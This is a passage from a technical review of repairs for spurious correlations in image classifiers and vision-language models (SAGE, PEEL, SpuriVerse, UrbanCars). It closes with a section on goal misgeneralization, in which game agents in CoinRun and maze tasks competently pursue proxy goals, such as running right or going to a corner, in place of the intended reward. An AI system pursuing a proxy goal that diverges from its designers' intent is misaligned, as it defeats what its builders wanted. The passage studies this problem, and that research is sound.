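Luo and colleagues describe no step for rejecting bad generated pictures and did not measure how often the pictures show the right class. Rare clusters can also reflect something harmless, such as an unusual pose. Because SAGE forms its clusters within each class, it has no cluster to copy if a combination is absent from the training set. It still helped on MetaShift, where no training picture shows a cat on a bench, perhaps because the test there uses a new setting rather than one associated with the other animal. On photographs of skin lesions, where hair and gel bubbles are cues, SAGE raised the area under the curve from 38.9% to 57.8%,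 a large gain, though random guessing would score 50%.

A simpler method starts from the classifier's mistakes. In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) find the area of a picture that misled the classifier, keep it, and have Stable Diffusion redraw the rest to match the true label. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 77.9%. The method can only work if the classifier makes mistakes on its training pictures, and a network trained long enough may make none.

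### Using the record of which pixels changed

Methods that edit or combine pictures produce information about which pixels they changed, but usually discard it once the picture is finished. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) uses this information as an extra training signal.

In their Waterbirds experiment, an image generator edits the surroundings of each bird. The program compares the picture before and after, and makes a mask M that is 1 where the pixels stayed much the same and 0 where they changed. Training then minimizes

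L = L_class + α ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_y(x)‖²

L_class is the usual classification loss, and f_y is the score for the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓ f_y measures how much a small change in each pixel would change that score. The second term therefore penalizes the network when the score depends on edited pixels, and α sets the size of the penalty.

Overall accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the edited pictures, and 80.7% with both the edited pictures and the penalty. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the penalty added only 0.9 points. The mask has to be roughly right but not exact. Making the bird's area 30% too large or too small lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. In a related test on locating birds, applying the penalty to the whole picture gave 61.1%, compared with 65.1% for the proper mask and 62.3% for no penalty.

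The penalty also discourages the network from learning the editor's artifacts, because these lie in the edited area. It would not help with background that the editor left unchanged, because the mask marks that background as part of the bird.

### Comparing the gains

The table gives published worst-group accuracies, along with average accuracy on CelebA:

| Repair | Extra labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CelebA average | MetaShift |
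| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 73–75% | 42–47% | 95–96% | 64–67% |
| Simple resampling | Groups, training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | not given | not given |
| Group DRO | Groups, training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 66.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Groups, validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 88.0% | 64.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups, validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 91.3% | 72.8% |
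| Background swapping, random backgrounds | Object location in 287 pictures | 93.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | Groups, validation | 93.0% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | 90.1% | 79.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes the accuracy for that group by more than half a percentage point. Results for the same method also vary between papers. For Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues report 91.4%, Luo and colleagues report 89.9%, and Roder and Schweighofer report 82.2%.

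Some methods received help beyond the labels in the second column. Roder and Schweighofer chose the settings for background swapping partly by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. Yazdan Parast and colleagues did the same for Diffusion Driven Balancing, and its score on Waterbirds depends on one of those settings, the number of pictures used to learn each class's new word. It scored 93.0% with 30 pictures, but between 89.9% and 90.5% with 10, 20 or 40. SAGE had no such help, so its 89.5% is more impressive than its place in the table suggests.

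All these classifiers are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, but the comparison is still uneven because some methods also use models trained on vast numbers of other images. SAGE and Diffusion Driven Balancing both use Stable Diffusion, and SAGE also uses CLIP. Someone with access to such models could instead build on a stronger network such as DINOv2, which does about as well on Waterbirds without any repair to the training set.

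The 80.7% from Nagano and colleagues does not belong in the table because it is overall accuracy. Their ordinary network scored 62.2% on that measure, while the other papers report 87% or more for the full training set, so the data or settings probably differed too.

When the cue is known and a few hundred balanced images are available, last-layer retraining is the obvious method to try first, since it takes minutes and does about as well as anything else on Waterbirds and CelebA. Background swapping is better when the cue is the background and there are no counterexamples. Generating images is worth the computing time mainly when nobody has labelled the groups or when the cue is hard to cut out. SAGE took about 17 hours of GPU time on Waterbirds and 152 on CelebA.

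### Artifacts and inherited cues

Edited pictures can introduce a new spurious cue. Suppose a training set contains real landbirds on land, real waterbirds on water, and repainted waterbirds on land. Among the pictures with land backgrounds, traces of repainting identify the waterbirds perfectly. A classifier could learn to use those traces, and it would then fail on a real waterbird in a field. Diffusion Driven Balancing scores high on real test pictures, which suggests that this isn't a major problem for that method. A cautious builder could still repaint some landbirds as other landbirds, so that the traces no longer predict the label. Background swapping largely avoids the problem because it cuts and pastes birds of both classes in the same way.

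Generators also have their own biases. Stable Diffusion will probably draw water around a waterbird, since most photographs of waterbirds show water. When Luo and colleagues added pictures from the unmodified generator, using only the class name as a prompt, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 73.2% to 70.5%. They did not test why, and ordinary training varied by about 4 points between runs, so this drop could be chance. Still, it shows that adding pictures does not automatically improve accuracy. With a quarter-sized batch from their own adapted generator, worst-group accuracy was 65.9%.

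The new words that a generator learns can carry a cue in the same way. If the example pictures all show waterbirds on water, the word for "waterbird" may come to include some water, and the generator may paint water around the bird. Yazdan Parast and colleagues therefore preferred to learn the words from counterexamples, taken from the labelled validation set or from training pictures with a high loss. This means the method works best when a few pictures of the missing group are already available.

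### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

When a classifier stops using a cue, it loses any accuracy the cue provided. On CelebA, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%, SAGE lowered it from 95.5% to 90.1%, and Diffusion Driven Balancing lowered it from 96.0% to 87.3%. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, where the average weights each group by its share of the training set.

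Some of this loss is unavoidable if future pictures resemble the training set, but its size depends on the choice of data. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier only on pictures with altered textures, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. When they mixed altered and ordinary pictures, accuracy fell only to 74.5%, and the share of decisions based on shape still rose to 30.6%, nearly as much as without the ordinary pictures. Training on a mixture of Mixed-Rand and original photographs from ImageNet-9 also preserved most of the accuracy on the originals, and 93.1% of predictions stayed the same when the background changed, slightly more than with Mixed-Rand alone.

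## What happens when only some cues are removed or some edits are wrong

The repairs described so far mostly deal with one known cue. Photographs usually contain several, so a repair may miss some. An edit can also go wrong, for example when an image generator changes the bird along with its background but the label stays the same. Either fault can make a classifier worse on pictures it used to get right.

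### Cars with two cues

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset with two planted cues, UrbanCars. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The researchers pasted each car onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and put another object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so, independently, does the object:

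| Background | Object | Share of training pictures | Pictures per type of car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Does not match | Matches the car | 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches the car | Does not match | 4.75% | 190 |
| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% | 10 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on new pictures in the same proportions as the training set. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background didn't match the car, and 11.2 points lower when only the other object didn't match. When neither matched, accuracy fell by 69.2 points to 28.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single misleading cue did fairly little harm because the other cue still pointed to the right answer.

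Li and colleagues then trained networks with group DRO and varied which cues it had labels for. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with pictures in the training proportions:

| Cues labelled | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
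| Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Reducing reliance on the background more than doubled the accuracy lost to a misleading object, and reducing reliance on the object did the same for a misleading background. The researchers named this effect after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Balancing the groups by dropping pictures had an even larger effect. When this was done with labels for the object only, a misleading background lowered accuracy by 60.2 points.

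Methods that infer the cue had the same problem. Just Train Twice depends on which pictures its first, briefly trained network gets wrong. After one pass through UrbanCars, that network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. With one pass of initial training, the final network's accuracy fell by 8.1 points when the background was wrong and by 13.3 when the object was wrong. With two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

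### The carton watermark

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for cues that occur together in ordinary photographs. They found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the validation carton pictures has one. They made a test set, ImageNet-W, by laying a transparent watermark over every ImageNet validation picture.

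The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark had this effect even when its characters differed from those in the training pictures. Across all the models tested, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average. Versions of CLIP not trained on ImageNet lost only 4 to 5 points, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points, perhaps because the web collections used to train CLIP also contain watermarked cartons.

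ImageNet-W can be used with background and texture tests to check whether reducing one natural cue increases reliance on another. Nearly every remedy the researchers tried on a ResNet-50 made at least one of these measures worse, but many of the changes were tiny. For example, training the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the background gap from 5.2 points to 5.7. It also raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36, but that is a difference of only three pictures, because the test has just 50 of cartons. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence of such trade-offs.

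Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited picture. It also trains a classifier that recognizes which kind of change a new picture contains and gives the matching layer more influence. On UrbanCars, this reduced the losses to 2.1 points for a wrong background, 2.7 for a wrong object and 5.9 for both. The builder still has to know every cue in advance and have an edit for each one.

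### Why removing one cue can break a group

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the Whac-A-Mole effect with a simple linear model. Every picture has a core feature and some spurious cues. Each of these agrees or disagrees with the label, independently of the others once the label is known. A cue is "covered" if the training edits set it at random, so that it no longer predicts the label.

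Each feature has a strength. For logistic regression with unlimited data, the strength is

s = ln(q / (1 − q))

where q is the share of training pictures in which the feature agrees with the label. This is 2.94 for a feature that agrees 95% of the time and 0 for one that agrees half the time. The classifier gets a group right exactly when this margin is above zero:

margin = core strength + uncovered cues that agree − uncovered cues that disagree

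Suppose the car has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the accompanying object 1.5. These correspond to agreeing with the label in about 73%, 88% and 82% of the training pictures. The margins are then:

| Group | Nothing covered | Background covered | Object covered | Both covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cues agree | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Only background disagrees | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |
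| Only object disagrees | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Both cues disagree | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

When only the object disagrees, the ordinary classifier is right because the car and background together outweigh the object (1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5). Covering the background lets the object outweigh the car (1 − 1.5 = −0.5), so the classifier becomes wrong. It also raises the margin of the worst group, in which both cues disagree, from −2.5 to −0.5, but the classifier still gets that group wrong. In this example, covering either cue alone causes errors in one group that was classified correctly and fixes no other group. Covering both cues makes the classifier right in every group.

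In general, covering a cue makes the classifier fail on a group if the cue agreed with the label there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the cue's strength. Covering a cue can't lower the worst group's margin, because all that group's remaining cues disagree with the label. In this model, worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as a builder covers more cues, though accuracy on other groups may fall.

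A builder doesn't always have to cover every cue, because the model classifies all groups correctly once the core is stronger than the uncovered cues combined. If the car in the example had a strength of 1.6, covering the background would be enough, since the remaining cue, the object, has a strength of only 1.5. A builder with limited time should therefore start with the strongest cue.

The rule assumes that every training picture is edited. In Alavi's simulations, 98.4% of the predicted losses appeared when every picture was edited, but only 35% appeared when half were left unedited, because the classifier still gave the covered cues some weight.

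### How many bad edits training can tolerate

Suppose a program meant to replace the background of a sedan also turns the sedan into a pickup truck, and the label remains "urban". If this picture passes the automatic check, it is a false accept, an edit that passed although it changed the core feature. Let δ be the share of training pictures that are false accepts, and p the share in which the core agreed with the label before editing. Bad edits reduce that share to

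p − δ(2p − 1)

The core must still be stronger than all the uncovered cues together. With balanced classes, Alavi shows that every group stays correct as long as δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

R is the sum of the strengths of the uncovered cues, and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)) converts that sum back into a share between 0 and 1.

If p = 0.95 and one uncovered cue agrees with the label 80% of the time, the cue's strength is ln 4, or about 1.39, so σ(R) is 0.8 and the tolerance is 0.15 / 0.9, or about 0.17. With two such cues uncovered, the tolerance falls to about 0.01. With every cue covered, R is 0, σ(R) is 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.5 for any p. Covering more cues therefore also makes editing mistakes less harmful.

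Unequal classes lower the tolerance, because an uncertain classifier favours the more common class. If one class makes up a share π of the pictures, R in the formula becomes R + |ln(π / (1 − π))|.

A single bad edit can make a classifier fail when the training data contain no exceptions to a spurious cue. Suppose the edits cover the background, and every urban car in the training set has an urban object beside it. One bad edit shows a pickup truck next to a fire hydrant, labelled "urban". At test time, a real pickup next to a fire hydrant should be labelled "country". A classifier that ignores the background can't get both right, so once it fits the bad edit, it fails on the real truck. In one simulation with 1,000 training pictures, a single bad edit accepted by mistake brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this.

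### The PEEL procedure

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL, for Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn. It starts with an ordinarily trained classifier and needs no group labels:

1. **Propose.** The builder lists possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. **Edit.** A program applies each edit to held-out pictures, and an automatic validator rejects those that seem to have changed the object.
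3. **Evaluate.** The program measures how much each kind of edit changes the classifier's score, on average and in either direction. An edit stays on the list only if it has more effect than harmless changes such as mirroring the picture. An audit then checks 50 accepted edits of each remaining kind, and the program drops any kind whose false-accept rate might exceed 15%. If none of the 50 is bad, the upper limit is 5.8%.
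4. **Learn.** The program retrains the classifier with every picture edited, adding a term that penalizes different predictions for the original and the edited version. It then repeats the process until no new edit passes.

Measuring scores in step 3, instead of counting changed labels, matters when a picture contains several cues that agree. Changing one of them rarely changes the label, because the others still point to the same label. In a test with eight planted cues, the version of PEEL that measured scores found all eight in every run, while a version that counted changed labels found none in three of five runs.

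A variant called MD-PEEL (for "mistake-driven") draws its proposals from the classifier's errors, so the builder does not have to write the list by hand. For each class, it compares up to 200 held-out pictures that the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong with the 500 training pictures that it got right most confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and CLIP scores each picture for the concepts in the descriptions. A language model then turns the differences into hypotheses, such as that rural landscapes and animals are more common in the pictures of urban cars that the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. The program tests each hypothesis by adding the suspected cue to some pictures and removing it from others.

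The harmless edits used for comparison need care because MD-PEEL selects pictures with extreme scores, and almost any large edit will make those scores less extreme. Alavi replaced backgrounds with others of the same type, which should not matter, and made similar placebo edits for the other cues. The original test wrongly confirmed 10 of these 30 edits. Adding placebos to the comparison removed the false alarms without changing which cues MD-PEEL finally chose.

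### Tests on deep networks

The theory describes linear classifiers, so Alavi tested it on a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures. Each picture had four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar pictures and 0.0% on the worst group. Covering all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% the network could reach from the animals alone.

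Alavi trained networks on all 16 combinations of covered cues and tested them on all 16 groups. Covering one more cue changed a group's accuracy significantly in 72.5% of cases, and 97.6% of these changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy dropped by 32.7 points on average when the newly covered cue agreed with the label and a cue that was still uncovered disagreed with it.

Groups in which all the disagreeing cues were already covered lost 8.5 points on average, contrary to the prediction that they would be unaffected. The network often couldn't recognize the animal and had been getting the right answer from the remaining cues.

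The effect was smaller on real photographs with a pretrained network. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds in which the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and a watermark agrees with it 90% of the time. Covering only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose by much more, from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered and 98.2% with both covered.

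False accepts were more harmful. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits bad lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The formula for balanced classes had predicted a tolerance of 10%. Only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, so Alavi then corrected the formula for unequal classes, which gave a tolerance of 3%. The corrected figure fits the results well, but it is not an independent prediction. With both cues covered, the corrected tolerance was 21%, and the network began to label everything as the more common class at about that share of bad edits. In the test with cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as bad edits increased, with no sharp threshold.

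The consistency term in PEEL's last step makes bad edits more harmful, because it trains the network to give a changed object the same label as the original. With both cues covered and 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it.

### UrbanCars with exact and generated edits

Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and compared PEEL with other remedies on it. The last three columns give changes in accuracy, in percentage points, as in the earlier table:

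| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 20.0% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 80.5% | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 |
| Last-layer retraining, both cues labelled | 86.9% | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| PEEL, hand-made list of edits | 94.1% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

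Just Train Twice shows the Whac-A-Mole effect again, while PEEL almost eliminates all three losses. MD-PEEL also reached 94.1% when choosing from a library of ready-made edits. Both versions had a large advantage because Alavi stored the car, the background and the object as separate layers. A program could therefore swap either cue perfectly and produce as many flawless counterexamples as needed. The 94.1% shows what good edits can achieve, but ordinary photographs don't come with such layers.

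With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0% over three runs (range 64.8% to 76.8%). That is far better than ordinary training but worse than last-layer retraining. ShortcutProbe, which searches the network's features for misleading directions and needs no group labels, also did better, at 88.5%.

The generated edits rarely damaged the object being classified; their main fault was that they often failed to change the cue. Across UrbanCars and the two bird datasets, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the type of background, although not all of them were meant to. In one UrbanCars run, a misleading background still lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, while a misleading object near the car lowered it by only 2.8. The generator had repainted the whole area around the car, which also removed the nearby object.

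The edits did little damage only when the generator was kept away from the object. In a trial without that protection, the generator redrew the object in 75% to 81% of edits. A vision-language model checked the edits, and 39% to 81% of those it accepted had altered the object. When the generator could paint only outside the object's outline, the trial found no wrongly accepted edits.

CLIP was no better as a validator in another experiment, where Alavi trained a network to search for edits by itself and used CLIP to check that the animal was still there. The network learned to cover most of a cat or dog picture with stripes, and most of the results passed the check. An edit passed if CLIP rated the original animal at least as likely as the other one, and with no animal visible the two were about equally likely.

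Generated edits raised worst-group accuracy on Spawrious from 55.1% to 73.2% on the hard one-to-one level and from 34.1% to 46.5% on the hard many-to-many level. They failed on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training. In two of the three runs, the audit rejected every edit that had passed the earlier test.

### Cues that nobody covered

No list of edits will include every cue, so it would help if training against some cues also protected a model against others. Alavi tested this by adding four more planted cues to the pictures of cats and dogs and covering only the original four. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups in which only the new cues were misleading. Of these 15 groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. The new cues still agreed with the label in 95% of the training pictures, so training still rewarded using them.

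Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, got a more encouraging result with large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Nobody can list all the correlations in the vast collections that train these models, so the researchers started from mistakes. Their dataset, SpuriVerse, took five steps to build:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
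2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious cue might explain. It picked 1,717, and human reviewers agreed on 194.
3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without. If an umbrella had led the model to answer "rainy" on a sunny day, one scene would be sunny with an umbrella and the other sunny without one.
4. Stable Diffusion made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that they matched.
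5. The researchers kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

This left 124 correlations, each with one real photograph and ten generated pictures that contain the cue. In the most common kinds, a visually dominant object distracts from the one in question (37%), or two things often appear together (33%), such as ski poles and skiing.

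The last step is less strict than it sounds, because a 30-point gap is a difference of only three pictures out of ten. A model with an even chance of being right on each picture, with or without the cue, would show a gap that large about 13% of the time. A case needed to pass with only one of three models, which makes passing by chance more likely. The human review makes it less likely that many of the 124 cases passed by chance.

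All 15 models tested scored below random guessing (40.7%) on the real photographs. The best scored 37.9%, although the same models correctly answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Scores below chance are unsurprising because every photograph contains something that suggests a wrong answer, and GPT-4o had already failed on it. Warning the models about spurious features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o from 16.1% to 41.9% and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 37.9% to 51.6%.

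Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on some of the correlations and tested them on others, about 25 in number, that the models had not seen in fine-tuning. "Unseen cues" in the table refers to the real photographs for these correlations:

| Fine-tuning pictures | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
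| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary pictures | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Real photographs with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated and ordinary pictures together | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Fine-tuning on generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unseen cues, from 35.2% to 78.4%. The generated pictures may have worked better than real photographs partly because there were ten times as many of them. Fine-tuning on them also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, by 14 points for Qwen and nearly 17 for Llama. Mixing in ordinary pictures recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain on unseen cues.

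This result probably differs from Alavi's because training rewarded different behavior. In Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs, the cues left uncovered still predicted the right answer. In the SpuriVerse fine-tuning pictures, the cue always suggests a wrong answer, so training rewards relying less on whatever stands out. The unseen correlations are also of the same general kinds as the ones used for fine-tuning, and the models had already learned a great deal about the objects in the pictures, whereas Alavi's network had to learn what cats and dogs look like from 8,000 small images.

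Yang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models learned to use the whole scene. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That would improve results on SpuriVerse, where the obvious answer is usually wrong, but worsen them on ordinary questions, where it is usually right. The drop on ordinary questions fits this explanation, but it would also occur if the models had stopped using helpful context. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching generated pictures without the cue could help show whether they use the whole scene or avoid the obvious answer. A model that uses the whole scene should still get those pictures right, while one that avoids the obvious answer should do worse.

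## Training game agents in deliberately confounded environments

Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when shortcut learning leads a game agent to competently pursue a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The two goals require nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. To study this, researchers deliberately add a confound to a game, much as Waterbirds adds one to images.

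### How the experiments work

The builder makes training levels in which the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to the same behaviour, for example by always putting the reward in the same place. After training, the agent plays distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less than pursuing the intended one. The builder also has to check that the agent is still competent in these levels, because an agent that falls into a pit earns no reward whichever goal it is pursuing.

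Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments of this kind and gave a formal definition. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through a level. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal from a list of possible goals, which gives the path a probability p_agt(τ). The other is that it was following a fixed rule from observations to actions, with no goal, which gives p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new levels and, on average,

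p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They tried this on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that a goal-pursuing agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The definition also doesn't specify how low the reward has to be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. In practice, researchers use simpler checks, such as whether the agent still does well in ordinary levels and how often it reaches the proxy goal in distinguishing ones.

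### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The game belongs to Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents avoided the obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

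The share of coins collected is misleading without a baseline, because an agent that just runs right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

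Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have influenced them.

The researchers then varied how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. Placing it at random in 2% of them, or about 2,000 levels, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. These levels serve as counterexamples, like those in an image training set, because the agent earns the reward in them only by going to the coin.

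The original agent could have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end, because both rules fit every training level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, so it had learned to move right.

The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the estimate on 950 test images. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

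### Cheese, keys and chests

In a second game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged this region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably partly because going to the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese. An agent learns little from a level that distinguishes the goal from the proxy if it loses almost no reward by pursuing the proxy there.

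In the third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever possible. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In these levels, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

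Unlike the other two proxies, collecting keys is a necessary step towards the intended goal. It also comes up more often than opening a chest, which may make it easier to learn.

### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that the agent could not rely on its position. They then put the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes in which it had to cross the red line to get there), favouring colour over shape. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward is equally consistent with "reach lines" and "reach yellow things".

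In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually matters more than colour. They trained 12 agents on one kind of goal object each (a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue), then trained copies on a second kind, which made 108 agents in all. They tested each agent for 100 episodes in each of 276 environments, one for every possible pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

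The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

They also fitted a model to the choices of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It estimates how strongly each feature of a training goal leads an agent to pursue other objects that share the feature:

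| Feature | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four shapes are stronger than any colour, but diamonds are weaker than both red and blue. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to other diamonds. Black is the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls are black too.

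The difference from the 2022 result may partly come from the size of the objects on the screen. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the original maze's images were shrunk so much before reaching the agent that a square in the largest mazes was only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The agent could hardly have preferred the red line in levels where it wasn't visible. In Brown and Young's mazes, each square was 16 pixels wide.

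Size can't fully explain the preference, though. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always clearly visible, and most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. A general preference for colour over shape would not explain this change, since the gem was the only yellow object in both tests.

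Their explanation is based on how a computer stores an image, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that uses the green channel has difficulty detecting a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. It can detect both a green line and a yellow gem in that channel, so it can choose the line by its shape.

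Some tests on black backgrounds support this account. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. But one result doesn't fit the account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one color channel against black, and expected them to prefer a yellow line to a red gem. The agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

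Chance also affects the agents' preferences. Some of these agents had opposite preferences even though they differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so their averages are more reliable than any single case, such as the agent trained on red diamonds, which could be due to chance.

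The two results are therefore less contradictory than they seem. The 89% comes from comparing one gem with one line, while Brown and Young averaged over many objects. Which feature an agent follows appears to depend on the colours and shapes, their size on the screen and the seed. The type of network may also matter, since the two teams used different ones. To learn which cue an agent prefers, a builder should test several versions of each cue and train several agents.

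### Goals that persist through later training

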